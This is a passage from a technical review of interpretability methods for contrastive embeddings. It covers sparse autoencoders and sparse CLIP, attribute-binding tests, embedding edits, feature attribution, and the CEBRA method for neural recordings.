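A more practical response is to specify the wanted concepts in advance. Kulkarni and colleagues remove the features that score worst on labelling and steering, and train additional features for concepts that the user supplies. They report average gains of 32.1% in interpretability and 14.5% in steerability. Some of the gain is to be expected, since they select features by these two properties. The method also gives up part of the SAE's advantage, which was that nobody had to choose the concepts.

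### Features shared by images and text

A feature that stands for the concept "dog" should respond to both a picture of a dog and the word "dog". According to Qin and colleagues, Papadimitriou and colleagues found that most features of sparse autoencoders trained on CLIP's joint space responded only to images or only to text. One might expect this given the modality gap.

A feature that responds to both images and text may not represent the same concept in each. Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, trained SAEs on four layers of Qwen2.5-VL, which generates text about images and is not a contrastive encoder. They had other models summarise the image regions and the text that activated each feature, and compare the summaries. In an ordinary SAE, 66% to 77% of the interpretable features responded to both images and text,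 but the summaries matched for only 29% to 33% of these.

To improve this, they divided each image into regions of related patches and added two penalties, one for features active in several regions and one for regions that activate many features. The share of matching summaries rose to between 32% and 37%, but far fewer features responded to both kinds of input. As a share of all interpretable features, those with matching summaries rose from 22.7% to 24.3% in one layer but fell in the other three, for instance from 25.2% to 17.6% in layer 10. One feature of the modified SAE responded to pugs in images and to the word "umpire" in text.

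Liao and colleagues also report that the active patches overlapped better with coherent regions, with the score in layer 15 rising from 0.516 to 0.594. The regions in this test come from the same procedure that defined the penalties, so the result shows that training achieved its goal, but not that the features became easier to understand. The comparison of summaries is more independent because the models that compared them had no part in training the SAE.

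### A change of basis without a larger dictionary

Kubaty, Marszałek and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptualizing Embeddings*, ask whether a larger dictionary is necessary at all. Their method, CEDAR, keeps the embedding's own dimensions and searches for a rotation $U$ after which a few coordinates carry most of the information. With $b$ as the mean embedding and $\Pi_k$ as the operation that keeps the $k$ coordinates of largest absolute value and sets the others to zero, it minimises

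$$\mathbb{E}_v\,\big\|\,v-\big(U^{-1}\,\Pi_k(U(v-b))+b\big)\big\|_1$$

$U$ is a rotation or reflection, so it can't make a coordinate look important by stretching it. If all the coordinates are kept instead of only $k$, the original embedding can be recovered exactly.

This works only if the embedding has no more independent concepts than dimensions. In the example with dogs, boats and chairs at 120° to each other, no pair of perpendicular axes can line up with all three. If most concepts in CLIP are in superposition, CEDAR should need more active coordinates than an SAE to reconstruct embeddings equally well.

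Kubaty and colleagues tested this on CLIP embeddings of ImageNet photographs, using 768 coordinates for CEDAR and 6,144 features for each SAE. They adjusted every method to reach the same reconstruction error and counted the active coordinates or features.

| Method | Active when 25% of variance is lost | Active when 35% is lost |
|---|---|---|
| CEDAR | 11.5 | 2.7 |
| SAE, BatchTopK | 4.2 | 1.6 |
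| SAE, TopK | 7.0 | 2.8 |
| SAE, Matryoshka | 8.1 | 3.4 |
| SAE, ReLU | 27.3 | 6.8 |

CEDAR was competitive with most of the SAEs at the higher error, but at the lower one it needed almost three times as many active coordinates as the best SAE. The larger dictionary seems to help when the reconstruction has to be more accurate. The comparison may favor CEDAR, which trained with about 10 active coordinates, while the TopK SAE trained with 64 active features and the BatchTopK SAE with 32. To match the errors, the experimenters had to cut both SAEs' active features far below these numbers.

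In a survey, 23 people compared lists of five concepts for eight images and tended to prefer CEDAR's lists to those of the Matryoshka SAE. Another 22 people more often selected CEDAR's concepts as relevant. Human preference is independent of the training goal, but eight images is a small sample. CEDAR names each axis after the word whose text embedding is closest to it, but an image can also have a strongly negative coordinate, which the name doesn't describe. For example, "lure" fits the fishing scenes at one end of an axis but not the images at the other.

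### Non-negative contrastive learning

One can train an encoder whose coordinates already have a meaning, instead of interpreting a finished embedding. Non-negative contrastive learning (NCL), which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, does this by keeping every coordinate non-negative, usually with a ReLU at the output.

The spectral contrastive loss shows why requiring nonnegative coordinates limits rotation. In the earlier example, inputs $a$ and $b$ pair with themselves 80% of the time, and the optimal embeddings were $(1, 0.775)$ and $(1, -0.775)$, or any rotation of these. The angle between them is 75.5°. If no coordinate can be negative, both embeddings must lie between the positive axes, which are 90° apart, so they can rotate by at most 14.5° in total. If $a$ and $b$ never pair with each other, their embeddings must be perpendicular, so they have to lie on the axes, at $(1.41,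 0)$ and $(0, 1.41)$, and the only other solution swaps the axes.

The same argument explains why the embeddings become sparse. The inner product of two non-negative vectors is zero only if no coordinate is active in both, so the encoder has to use different coordinates for unrelated inputs to make them dissimilar. The loss becomes that of non-negative matrix factorisation, an older method for splitting data into additive parts.

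Cui, Zhang and Hu (2026) summarise the resulting guarantee in *Bayesian Gated Non-Negative Contrastive Learning*. Suppose each input belongs to hidden classes with some probability, the two members of a positive pair are drawn independently from one class, and the embedding has as many coordinates as there are classes. Each coordinate of the ideal embedding is then proportional to the probability of a different class, with the classes in any order. The example with 14.5° of leeway shows that non-negativity alone doesn't completely fix the axes. Inputs that clearly belong to a single class help to fix them.

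Cui and colleagues argue that NCL has trouble with common features. A blue sky appears in both members of a positive pair, so the loss strengthens its coordinate, but it also appears in many negatives, so the loss weakens it again. Their version adds a small network that switches coordinates on or off for each image. With $m$ as the vector of switches, they minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_m\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCE}}(z\odot m)\big]+\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(m\mid x)\,\|\,p(m)\big)$$

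where $z\odot m$ is the embedding with some coordinates switched off, $q$ is the network's distribution over switches, and $p$ is a fixed distribution under which each switch is on with probability $\rho$. The second term discourages the network from leaving too many coordinates on.

Semantic consistency, the measure of interpretability used here, is high if a coordinate is active for images of only one class. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it was 1.0% for ordinary contrastive learning, 14.9% for NCL and 36.1% for the gated version. The accuracy of linear probes also rose slightly, from 68.3% for ordinary contrastive learning to 69.6% for NCL and 70.4% for the gated version.

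Training never uses the class labels, so in that sense the measure is independent of the training goal. But it equates readability with responding to a single class. A coordinate that responded to every blue sky would be easy to understand but would score badly. The comparison with ordinary contrastive learning is also uninformative. If every coordinate is active for every image, the score is automatically 1 divided by the number of classes, even if the embedding contains readable directions that don't line up with the axes.

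The theory for the gate raises another concern. It predicts that the gate switches off a feature present in a share $\pi$ of images when

$$\gamma\,\pi(1-\pi)<\lambda\log(1/\rho)$$

where $\gamma$ depends on the temperature. The left-hand side is the same for a feature in 99% of images as for one in 1%. By this criterion the gate would remove rare features along with common ones, which would be a serious drawback for anyone searching scientific data for something unusual.

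### Sparse CLIP

Qin and colleagues trained CLIP with the same restriction. They added a ReLU to the output of both encoders and made the output 72 times wider, from 768 to 55,296 coordinates. In smaller trials, the ReLU alone reduced accuracy, and widening the output helped only with the ReLU. They trained the full models on 2.2 billion image-text pairs. The table compares a dense model with two of these models, which had different lower limits on the temperature.

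| Model | Active coordinates (%) | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Average of six classification tests (%) | Right image ranked first (%) | Right caption ranked first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 100 | 78.0 | 75.1 | 45.5 | 62.7 |
| Sparse | 0.66 | 77.1 | 75.6 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| Sparse+ | 0.47 | 77.0 | 75.1 | 41.8 | 57.0 |

Classification performance hardly dropped, but performance at matching images with captions fell by up to 5.7 percentage points. Qin and colleagues suggest this is because the sparse models concentrate on the main subject of an image, while the captions in this test usually mention several things. The wider output gives the image encoder 14% more parameters, so the dense model isn't an exact control.

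Unlike the features that Papadimitriou and colleagues found with SAEs, most of these features respond to both images and text. A coordinate that is active only for images adds nothing to an image's inner product with any caption, but it makes the image's vector longer, so rescaling to length 1 lowers every similarity. This may be why training avoids such coordinates. One can name a feature that responds to text by finding the words that activate it most. Some names changed during training. For example, the strongest words for one feature went from "goatee" to "Ryan Gosling" to "David Beckham".

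The loss rewards something close to agreement between words and images on a feature, so that agreement is not an independent test. Clarity is more independent because a different network scores the images. Sparse+ scored 0.559 on ImageNet, compared with about 0.52 for the two SAEs and 0.485 for the dataset as a whole. But the scoring network is another CLIP model, trained on the same kind of pairs, and may share the same biases. At least one of the SAEs was also trained on a smaller CLIP model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of building sparsity into training.

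Editing the features can also change a system's output. Qin and colleagues connected Sparse+ to a language model and asked the combined system to name the main subject of each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs. When they switched off the features most associated with the correct label and increased those for another label chosen at random, the answers shifted from the correct label towards the new one. Changing one or two features worked well, but strong changes to many features often produced abnormally long, garbled answers.

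### Structured contrastive learning

In *Structured Contrastive Learning for Interpretable Latent Representations*, Shen, Tu and Shi (2025) assign roles to parts of the embedding in advance. Some coordinates are supposed to stay the same under a transformation such as rotating a sensor, others are supposed to change, and the rest are free. Let $D$ be 1 minus the cosine similarity, $x'$ the transformed input and $x^{-}$ an unrelated one. They add this term to the loss for the main task:

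$$\frac{D(f_{\text{inv}}(x),f_{\text{inv}}(x'))}{\big[1+\beta D(f_{\text{var}}(x),f_{\text{var}}(x'))\big]\,D(f_{\text{inv}}(x),f_{\text{inv}}(x^{-}))}$$

The loss falls if the invariant parts of $x$ and $x'$ become more alike or their variant parts become more different. With $\beta=1$ and distances of 0.1 between the invariant parts, 0.5 between the variant parts and 0.8 to the unrelated input, the loss is 0.083. If the variant parts were identical, it would be 0.125. But once the invariant parts match perfectly, the loss is zero however much the variant parts differ, so the incentive to separate the variant parts fades as the invariant parts become more alike.

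On accelerometer recordings of six activities, the method reached 86.65% accuracy, compared with 84.90% for a version without variant coordinates. Rotating the sensor left 95.38% of the method's predictions unchanged, compared with 95.11% for the other version. On heart recordings, the similarity between a signal and a time-shifted copy rose from 0.25 to 0.91. All the coordinates in that experiment were invariant, so it didn't test the division into parts.

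These results show that the embedding became more robust, but they are weak evidence that it became more interpretable, because the loss directly optimises the similarity between shifted copies. Shen and colleagues also show t-SNE maps in which the activities form clearer clusters, and they interpret the spread within each cluster as a sign that individual recordings remain distinct. But t-SNE doesn't preserve how spread out a cluster is, so the maps can't show this. The loss requires only that the variant coordinates differ between $x$ and $x'$, not that they represent the rotation in any orderly way. A more direct test would be to train two probes to predict the sensor's angle, one on the invariant coordinates and one on the variant coordinates. If the division works as intended, only the second probe should succeed.

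## Interventions and tests of behaviour

An encoder has behaviour only as part of a system that uses its embeddings. That system might be a search engine that returns the images closest to a query, a classifier that uses CLIP embeddings to choose between labels, or a language model that takes image embeddings as input and writes about the picture. One system can depend on a feature that another does not use, so each needs its own tests.

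### Which directions can change a label

For CLIP's choice between labels, simple algebra identifies the directions that matter. Let $v$ be an image embedding and let $t_1$ and $t_2$ be the embeddings of two candidate labels, all of length 1. CLIP picks the first label over the second if

$$v^{\top}(t_1-t_2) > 0$$

Adding a step of size $\delta$ along a direction $d$ to an image embedding changes the difference between its scores for labels $t_1$ and $t_2$ by $\delta\,d^{\top}(t_1-t_2)$. Rescaling the embedding to length 1 afterwards doesn't change the sign of that difference. If $d$ is perpendicular to $t_1-t_2$, no step along it can change the choice between the two labels, even if a probe can accurately read a feature from it. Ten labels have at most nine independent differences, so in a 512-dimensional embedding at least 503 dimensions can hold readable information that has no effect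 on which of the ten labels scores highest. Whether CLIP uses coat colour therefore depends on the set of labels as well as on the embedding.

A concept's weight in a description is also a poor measure of its influence. Kamiya and colleagues, who used SpLiCE to describe CLIP's prompts in words, derived how the cosine $s$ between an image $f$ and a prompt $z$ responds to a small increase in the weight of a word with vector $c$. The change is proportional to

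$$f^{\top}c - s\,z^{\top}c$$

If the word's vector points the same way as the prompt, $c = z$ and the two terms cancel. Raising a word's weight slightly can therefore have no effect even when that word makes up the whole description, because rescaling undoes the change. Across their 11 datasets, larger changes in the descriptions tended to accompany larger gains in accuracy. But they didn't alter a concept and measure accuracy again, so the changed words may not have contributed to the gains.

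### Tests of word order

Attribute binding means representing which attribute belongs to which object. "A red cube and a blue sphere" and "a blue cube and a red sphere" contain the same words, so a system that treats a caption as an unordered bag of words can't tell them apart.

In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) built a benchmark called ARO to test this. Each item in its two main parts pairs a photograph with a correct caption and a caption in which two elements are swapped, so guessing gives 50%. With swapped attributes (28,748 items), CLIP was right 62% of the time. With swapped relations, such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse" (23,937 items), it scored 59% or 63%; the paper gives both figures. An average over all relation items would be lower than either figure and close to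 guessing, because nearly two-thirds of the items concern "to the left of" or "to the right of", on which CLIP scored 49%.

They also asked why ordinary tests had missed the problem. When CLIP had to find a caption for each of 5,000 photographs in COCO, it ranked a correct one first 50.3% of the time. After they shuffled all the words in every caption, the figure was 34.1%. They call such losses marginal, which understates a fall of a third, though part of it may come from the strangeness of shuffled text rather than the loss of order. Still, a system that depended on word order could hardly find the right caption among thousands this often without it. Few photographs in a collection differ only in how the same things are arranged, so the words alone usually identify the caption. The same is true of training batches, so the contrastive loss seldom rewards the use of word order.

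NegCLIP, the proposed remedy, fine-tunes CLIP on COCO with swapped captions as extra negatives and with similar images in each batch. This raised the score for relations to about 80%, compared with 64% after fine-tuning without these negatives. Accuracy rose from 57% to 100% on "eating" and from 47% to 99% on "wearing", but stayed at 50% on "to the left of" and "to the right of". A reader can reject a caption in which grass eats a horse without seeing the image, but a horse can plausibly stand on either side of a tree. NegCLIP may therefore have learned which captions make sense rather than how the things in an image are arranged.

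Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this possibility in *SugarCrepe*. They scored captions with two text-only models, one for plausibility and one for grammar. On 9 of 10 existing benchmark tasks, these models did better than the best of 17 CLIP models. Hsieh and colleagues then had ChatGPT write more sensible false captions, checked them by hand, and kept a subset on which the text-only models did no better than chance. The table shows the percentage of correct choices when the false caption swaps two elements.

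| Model | Swaps made by simple rules | Swaps in SugarCrepe |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 71.6 | 63.3 |
| CLIP fine-tuned on ordinary captions | 68.8 | 70.8 |
| NegCLIP | 94.4 | 75.3 |
| People | 100 | 99.5 |

NegCLIP's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning shrinks from 25.6 points to 4.5. The benchmark score had changed much more than the model's use of the image.

### Binding inside each modality

A poor score on these tests may mean either that the embeddings lack the information or that the comparison between image and text fails to use it. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) separated these explanations in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*. They used rendered scenes with two objects, either simple shapes (CLEVR) or animals (PUG:SPAR). In PUG:SPAR, an object's attributes depend on its position, so they made PUG:SPARE, a version without this shortcut.

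For each kind of object, they trained one linear probe to read its attribute from the image embedding alone and another from the text embedding alone. The test scenes combined attributes and objects in ways that the training scenes had not. The table gives test accuracy in percent. Guessing would score 50% on the choice between two captions and 12% or 25% on the probes.

| Scenes | CLIP's choice of caption | Probe on images | Probe on text | Choice after a linear map |
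|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 58 | 96 | 100 | 95 |
| PUG:SPAR | 53 | 99 | 99 | 97 |
| PUG:SPARE | 50 | 95 | 100 | 94 |

Chance is too low a baseline for the probes. If the two objects have different colours, an embedding that records only which colours are present lets a probe be right half the time. Koishigarina and colleagues therefore trained encoders to recognise the attributes in a scene without linking them to objects. Probes on these encoders reached 66% for images and 85% for text. The evidence for binding in CLIP is the margin by which its probes exceed these figures, which is large for images and modest for text.

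A small example shows how both embeddings can contain the binding while their cosine ignores it. Let the first coordinate stand for the things in the scene, and let the other two be available for binding:

| Scene | Image embedding | Text embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Red cube, blue sphere | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | (0.8, 0, 0.6) |
| Blue cube, red sphere | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | (0.8, 0, −0.6) |

A probe can read the arrangement perfectly from the second coordinate of the image embedding or the third coordinate of the text embedding. But every image has a cosine of 0.64 with both captions, so CLIP's choice between them would be arbitrary. Moving the third text coordinate into second place would raise the image's cosine with the right caption to 1 and lower its cosine with the wrong one to 0.28.

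Koishigarina and colleagues learned such a correction from data. They kept both encoders frozen and replaced the inner product $v^{\top}t$ with $v^{\top}At$, where $A$ is a matrix trained with swapped captions as negatives. Ordinary CLIP corresponds to the identity matrix. Accuracy rose to 94–97% (last column of the table). The cosine similarity between the weights of the image and text probes also rose, from 0.09–0.20 to 0.65–0.78. A linear map can't add information about a scene to an embedding, so the binding must already have been there. A system could therefore use it, although CLIP as released doesn't do so for this choice.

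The map helped less with photographs. On SugarCrepe's swaps, accuracy rose from 62% to 74% when the map was trained on COCO, the source of SugarCrepe's images. Hsieh and colleagues had reached 71% with ordinary fine-tuning on COCO, without swapped captions, so much of that gain may come from training on COCO itself. A map trained on another collection reached 68%.

Another test was to detect whether a single red sphere was present among green spheres and red cubes, which requires combining colour and shape. Linear classifiers on CLIP's image embeddings exceeded 80% accuracy with up to 35 objects, while CLIP's own comparison of images with captions stayed at chance. Koishigarina and colleagues note that LLaVA-1.5, a language model that receives images through a CLIP encoder, had done poorly on a similar task. The feature may therefore be readable in the encoder but unused by LLaVA. The comparison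 isn't exact, because LLaVA receives a separate vector for each image patch, while the classifiers used a single embedding of the image.

### How much binding a single vector holds

High probe accuracy doesn't mean that the embedding contains nearly all the binding information. In *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measure the information itself. Let $F$ record which features are present in a scene, $O$ which objects are present, and $Z$ the model's representation. Their normalised measure is

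$$\frac{I(O;Z\mid F)}{H(O\mid F)}$$

The denominator is the uncertainty about the objects that remains once the features are known, and the numerator is the amount of that uncertainty the representation removes. If a scene is equally likely to contain a red cube and a blue sphere or a blue cube and a red sphere, the features are the same in both cases and one bit of uncertainty remains. A bag of words removes none of it. A probe that is right 90% of the time, and always 90% confident, leaves 0.47 bits, so it recovers 53% of the binding information. At 96% accuracy and matching confidence, it recovers 76%.

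Huang and colleagues applied the measure to several pretrained vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches and also produce one summary vector. In scenes with several objects, the summary vector held less than half of the binding information, mostly as products between coordinates. The patch vectors together held nearly all of the binding information. A language model that receives every patch vector can therefore have access to information that is lost to a search engine that stores only one vector per image.

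The patch vectors also allow a repair that leaves CLIP's parameters unchanged. *BindCLIP* (2026) scores a caption by matching its words to image patches at several depths of the network. It reports better results than ordinary CLIP on ARO, SugarCrepe and What'sUp, with the clearest gains on relations. A lesion test, which disables part of a system while it runs, traced the handling of spatial arrangement to this matching step.

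### Replacing an object in an embedding

Probes and learned maps leave the embedding as it is. Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, edited it. They first found that CLIP's embedding of a scene with two objects is close to a sum of two object vectors, $u_{o_1}+u_{o_2}$. They estimated each object's vector by averaging the embeddings of scenes that contain it. Such sums explained 90% or more of the variance in text embeddings and between 75% and 84% in image embeddings. To turn a red cube into a green one, they subtracted the old object's vector and added the new one's:

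$$\tilde z = f(x) - u_{\text{red cube}} + u_{\text{green cube}}$$

They then checked whether probes recognised the new objects and whether the edited embedding retrieved the intended scene. With CLIP's image embeddings of CLEVR scenes, the probes scored 98% and retrieval scored 100%. On PUG:SPARE, the scores were 94% and 86%, or 95% and 94% when they also accounted for the object's position in the averages.

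The retrieval scores are more informative than the probe scores. In the test of whether sums of object vectors could replace whole scenes, probes scored 90% on PUG:SPARE even with a random baseline encoder. Retrieval scored 25% with that encoder and 93% with CLIP. Uselis and colleagues report no random baseline for the edits, so part of the 94% may be easy to achieve.

Retrieval here means using one image embedding to find another, since the same test also ran on DINO, which has no text encoder. The edit therefore changes what an image search would return. The test doesn't show that CLIP would then pick the matching caption, and matching images to captions is where CLIP fails to use binding.

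The source of the object vectors also mattered. When they came from captions that mention a single object, the probe score for edited text embeddings fell from 99% to 69%. An object's vector apparently depends on whether the object appears alone, so a vector taken from one setting may not be the right replacement in another.

This additive structure can represent binding only if the object vectors are not themselves sums of concept vectors. If they were, a red cube and a blue sphere would give

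$$u_{\text{red}}+u_{\text{cube}}+u_{\text{blue}}+u_{\text{sphere}}$$

and so would a blue cube and a red sphere. Multiplication removes the tie. Let red and cube each be +1, let blue and sphere each be −1, and let one coordinate of the object vector be the product of colour and shape. A red cube and a blue sphere then each give +1, for a total of 2, while a blue cube and a red sphere each give −1, for a total of −2.

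Uselis and colleagues found no such simple rule in CLIP. A small network couldn't reproduce the mapping from concepts to object vectors, which seemed to differ from one combination to the next. They infer that each encoder largely memorises its combinations, which would make it hard for the two encoders to produce matching vectors for new ones. Transformers they trained from scratch on synthetic scenes learned multiplicative rules and handled unseen objects, provided the training data covered enough combinations. The binding failure therefore comes from how CLIP was trained rather than from a limit on what a single vector can express.

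### Changing the picture, a component or a feature

An intervention can also change the picture. Goh and colleagues reported in 2021 that CLIP labelled an apple as an iPod when a paper label reading "iPod" was stuck to it. They also found multimodal neurons, single units in CLIP that respond to the same subject in photographs, drawings and writing. The label test shows that writing can decide the classification, but not which neurons are responsible. It also needs comparison pictures, one with a blank label to control for hiding part of the apple and one with an unrelated word to control for the presence of writing.

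Removing a component tests its role more directly. Gandelsman and colleagues (2024) wrote CLIP's image embedding as a sum of contributions from parts of the network, including its attention heads, which pass information between image patches. They described many of the heads in words and removed some that responded to misleading cues such as the background, which made CLIP's classifications less dependent on those cues. The size of the effect depends on what replaces the removed term. Setting the term to zero may produce an embedding unlike that of any real image, and replacing it with the head's average contribution keeps the embedding closer to real ones. Removing the same number of randomly chosen heads shows how much any removal would change the result.

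*TIE* (2026) shows why the size of a change to a representation is not a reliable measure of its effect. It examines how CLIP's text encoder links attributes to objects in prompts for image generators. Related and unrelated word pairs overlapped substantially in the cosine similarities and distances between their embeddings. Masking first-layer attention to the attribute changed the representation much less than a comparison mask did, yet it raised the loss rate, the paper's measure of failure, by 58.5 percentage points. General damage to the representation is therefore unlikely to explain the increase.

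Sparse autoencoders let experimenters change one learned feature at a time. Pach and colleagues (2025) increased the activation of such features in CLIP's image encoder and found that a language model attached to it began to write about the corresponding concepts. Qin and colleagues obtained similar shifts by editing the features of Sparse CLIP. These tests measure what the larger system writes, so they give more direct evidence about behaviour than a gallery of images that activate a feature.

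### Heatmaps for supervised contrastive models

Feature attribution tries to show which parts of a particular input determined the output, usually as a heatmap over an image. In *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Arrighi, Belloni and colleagues (2026) asked whether these heatmaps are more faithful for encoders trained with SupCon than for networks trained to output class labels.

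They mainly used Grad-CAM, which works on the last set of feature maps in a convolutional network. For each map $A_l$, it averages over all positions how strongly the score of the chosen class would respond to a change in the map. With this average as the weight $\alpha_l$, the heatmap is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{1}{512}\sum_{l=1}^{512}\alpha_l A_l\Big)$$

A SupCon encoder does not output class scores, so Arrighi and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the frozen encoder. The heatmaps therefore reflect the encoder and classifier combined.

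One test of a heatmap's faithfulness removes pixels from most to least important, according to the heatmap, and tracks the score of the predicted class. If the heatmap is faithful, the score should drop quickly, leaving a small area under the curve. On CIFAR-10, the area was 0.27 for supervised contrastive learning (SupCon) and 0.37 for an ordinary classifier. On a 50-class subset of ImageNet, it was 0.10 for SupCon and 0.17 for the classifier. Triplet loss, another contrastive method, scored 0.19 on the ImageNet subset, worse than the classifier, so the advantage doesn't extend to contrastive training in general. On the same subset, SupCon's heatmaps for different classes were also more alike than the classifier's, which makes them less useful for explaining why the model chose one class over another.

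Arrighi and colleagues point out that images with missing pixels are unlike anything in training, and SupCon models may respond to them more reliably, so the test may work better on SupCon even if its heatmaps are no more faithful. Removing pixels in random order would help separate the two explanations. Suppose the area for random removal were 0.12 for SupCon and 0.30 for the classifier. Removing them in heatmap order would then lower the area by only 0.02 for SupCon but by 0.13 for the classifier, and the ranking would reverse. The SupCon models were also trained with stronger augmentations, including colour changes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

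### From a successful edit to an explanation

An edit can change the output as predicted even if the edited feature doesn't normally determine the output. One reason is that the edited embedding may be unlike any natural one. Suppose black and white cats differ by 0.2 along a colour direction, and someone adds 3 units of that direction to an embedding of length 1. If the original embedding is perpendicular to the colour direction, the result lies within 19° of that direction whatever the picture showed, so little of the original image is left. The garbled answers that Qin and colleagues saw after strong changes to many features may have a similar cause.

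To keep an edited embedding close to natural ones, researchers can measure how much natural embeddings vary along the direction of the edit, stay within that range, and increase the step gradually. They can also check whether the edited embedding is about as far from its nearest natural neighbour as natural embeddings usually are from theirs. The retrieval test of Uselis and colleagues is a partial check, because the edited embedding had to be closer to the intended scene than to the others but could still be far from all of them.

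An edit can also change a system's output through a route that the system never uses on real inputs. Suppose an embedding has two coordinates. The first is +1 for black cats and −1 for white cats, and the second is 0 for every real photograph. If a classifier's score is three times the second coordinate, coat colour has no effect on the score of a real photograph. But if someone takes (1, 1) as the colour direction, adding it to an embedding raises the score by 3, and the edit appears to show that the classifier uses colour.

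Even with a small step, the experimenter has to split the direction into the part along which real embeddings vary and the rest, and test each part separately. Here, a step along (1, 0) would leave the score unchanged. The experimenter can also compare rendered pictures that differ only in fur colour. If changing the picture doesn't change the score but editing the embedding does, the edit has activated a dormant route.

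An edit that has no effect is also ambiguous. If the embedding represents colour in two places and the classifier can use either, removing one may not change the classifier's output. Removing both at once would reveal that the classifier depends on colour.

Striking examples are easy to find among thousands of features and images. Qin and colleagues tested 50,000 photographs, which protects against choosing convenient ones. But success with a few features is weak evidence about the rest, because in Kulkarni and colleagues' tests, how well a feature fit its label only weakly predicted how well it steered. In a sounder test, researchers choose the features, images and size of the edit in advance and report every outcome. They also repeat the edit with random directions of the same length, and count changes to outputs that should have stayed the same. If an edit meant to change coat colour also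 changes the animal's breed and the room it is in, the direction represents more than colour.

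## Contrastive embeddings in neuroscience

Electrodes in a rat's brain can follow a hundred neurons at once, giving a hundred numbers for every fraction of a second. Neuroscientists often compress these into two or three numbers and plot them, hoping to see what the neurons represent. *Learnable latent embeddings for joint behavioural and neural analysis* (Schneider, Lee and Mathis, 2023) introduced CEBRA, a contrastive encoder for this purpose. Brain recordings usually come with a record of where the animal was or how it moved, and CEBRA can use that record to define the positive pairs. Using behaviour this way makes the embeddings easier to interpret, but part of what they show then comes from the experimenter's choice of pairs.

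### How CEBRA chooses its pairs

For most recordings, the encoder takes ten consecutive time bins (a quarter of a second in the rat data) of activity from all the neurons and outputs a unit vector. The experimenter chooses how to form the positive pairs.

CEBRA-Time pairs moments close together in time, without using behaviour. Like the speech model of van den Oord and colleagues, it rewards the encoder for representing whatever changes slowly.

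CEBRA-Behaviour pairs moments with similar behaviour. If the behaviour falls into categories, any moment in the anchor's category can be the positive. For continuous behaviour, such as a rat's position along a track, CEBRA picks a random moment and measures how far the rat moved over a short interval. If the rat moved 6 cm to the right, the positive for an anchor at 80 cm is the moment when the rat was closest to 86 cm. That moment may come from a different lap several minutes later, so this rule links laps that CEBRA-Time would never pair directly.

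In the rat experiments, a hybrid mode used both behaviour and time to train three of the embedding's five coordinates. It used only time to train the other two, so they could capture activity unrelated to the labels.

The negatives are usually random moments from the whole recording. The experimenter can make the embedding ignore a factor, such as which animal a recording came from, by drawing both positives and negatives evenly across that factor's values. The factor then no longer helps to identify the positive.

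Each comparison is all or nothing, even for continuous behaviour, so a negative recorded 10 cm from the anchor counts the same as one recorded 100 cm away. In principle this doesn't matter, because nearby moments are sampled as positives more often and the ideal similarity depends on those frequencies. In practice, rare behaviours such as very fast movements appear in few pairs, so the encoder gets little training on them. CEBRA offers balanced sampling for categories, but for a continuous label the experimenter would have to write a custom sampling rule.

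### The loss as a measure of fit

For an anchor $x$, a positive $y^{+}$ and $n$ negatives $y_i$, CEBRA minimises the average of

$$-\psi(x,y^{+}) + \log\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{\psi(x,y_i)}$$

where $\psi$ is the similarity of the two embeddings divided by the temperature. This is InfoNCE with the positive left out of the sum.

An encoder that has learned nothing gives every pair the same similarity, so its loss with $n$ negatives is $\ln n$, or 6.24 for 512 negatives. When $n is large, the lowest possible loss is $\ln n$ minus the KL divergence between the distributions of positives and negatives. If the sampling rule draws positives evenly from one-twentieth of the recording, this divergence is $\ln 20$, or about 3.0, so the loss can't fall below about 3.24.

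Schneider and colleagues use the loss to compare hypotheses about what neurons represent. They trained encoders on the rat data with position, direction of travel, or both as labels, and found that the combination was the most informative. Shuffled labels gave a considerably higher loss.

Such comparisons need care because labels differ in how far they can lower the loss. Two equally common directions can lower it by at most $\ln 2$, or 0.69, while twenty equally common positions can lower it by up to 3.0. A lower loss for position than for direction therefore doesn't show that the neurons represent position more faithfully. Comparing position alone with position and direction together is more informative because, unless the encoder is overfitting, adding direction can lower the loss only if the neurons distinguish the two directions.

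### Synthetic neurons with known factors

Schneider and colleagues simulated 100 neurons to test whether CEBRA recovers latent factors. They drew a behaviour variable $c$ uniformly between 0 and $2\pi$, then drew two latent factors from a normal distribution centred on $(c, 2\sin c)$. A random invertible network turned these factors into firing rates, and the spike counts varied randomly around those rates. They scored each embedding by the $R^2$ of a linear regression from the embedding to the true factors.

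Over 100 runs, CEBRA-Behaviour scored significantly higher than t-SNE, UMAP (a similar mapping method) and pi-VAE, a variational autoencoder that also uses behaviour labels. But CEBRA-Behaviour received $c$ as its label, and the variances that Schneider and colleagues used imply that $c$ explains about 89% of the variation in the first factor and 91% in the second. An embedding from which a linear regression could recover only $c$ and $\sin c$ would therefore score about 0.9. The comparison with pi-VAE is fair in this respect, but t-SNE and UMAP did not receive the label.

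The theory has a similar limitation. The identifiability theorem requires the loss to match how the latent factors vary within positive pairs. When behaviour defines the pairs, the experimenter can ensure this match, but Schneider and colleagues note that CEBRA then identifies the behaviour variable itself. This explains why the embeddings are good for decoding behaviour, but it doesn't guarantee that they will reveal a neural factor the experimenter hasn't measured.

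### The ring in the rat hippocampus

The best-known CEBRA embedding comes from recordings that Grosmark and Buzsáki published in 2016. Four rats ran back and forth along a 1.6-metre track with water at each end, while electrodes recorded 48 to 120 neurons per animal in the hippocampus. This region contains place cells, which fire when an animal is in a particular place. On a narrow track, many of them fire in only one direction of travel, so their activity when the rat is mid-track depends on which way it is running. The combined activity of the cells should therefore trace a loop during each round trip, even though the track is straight.

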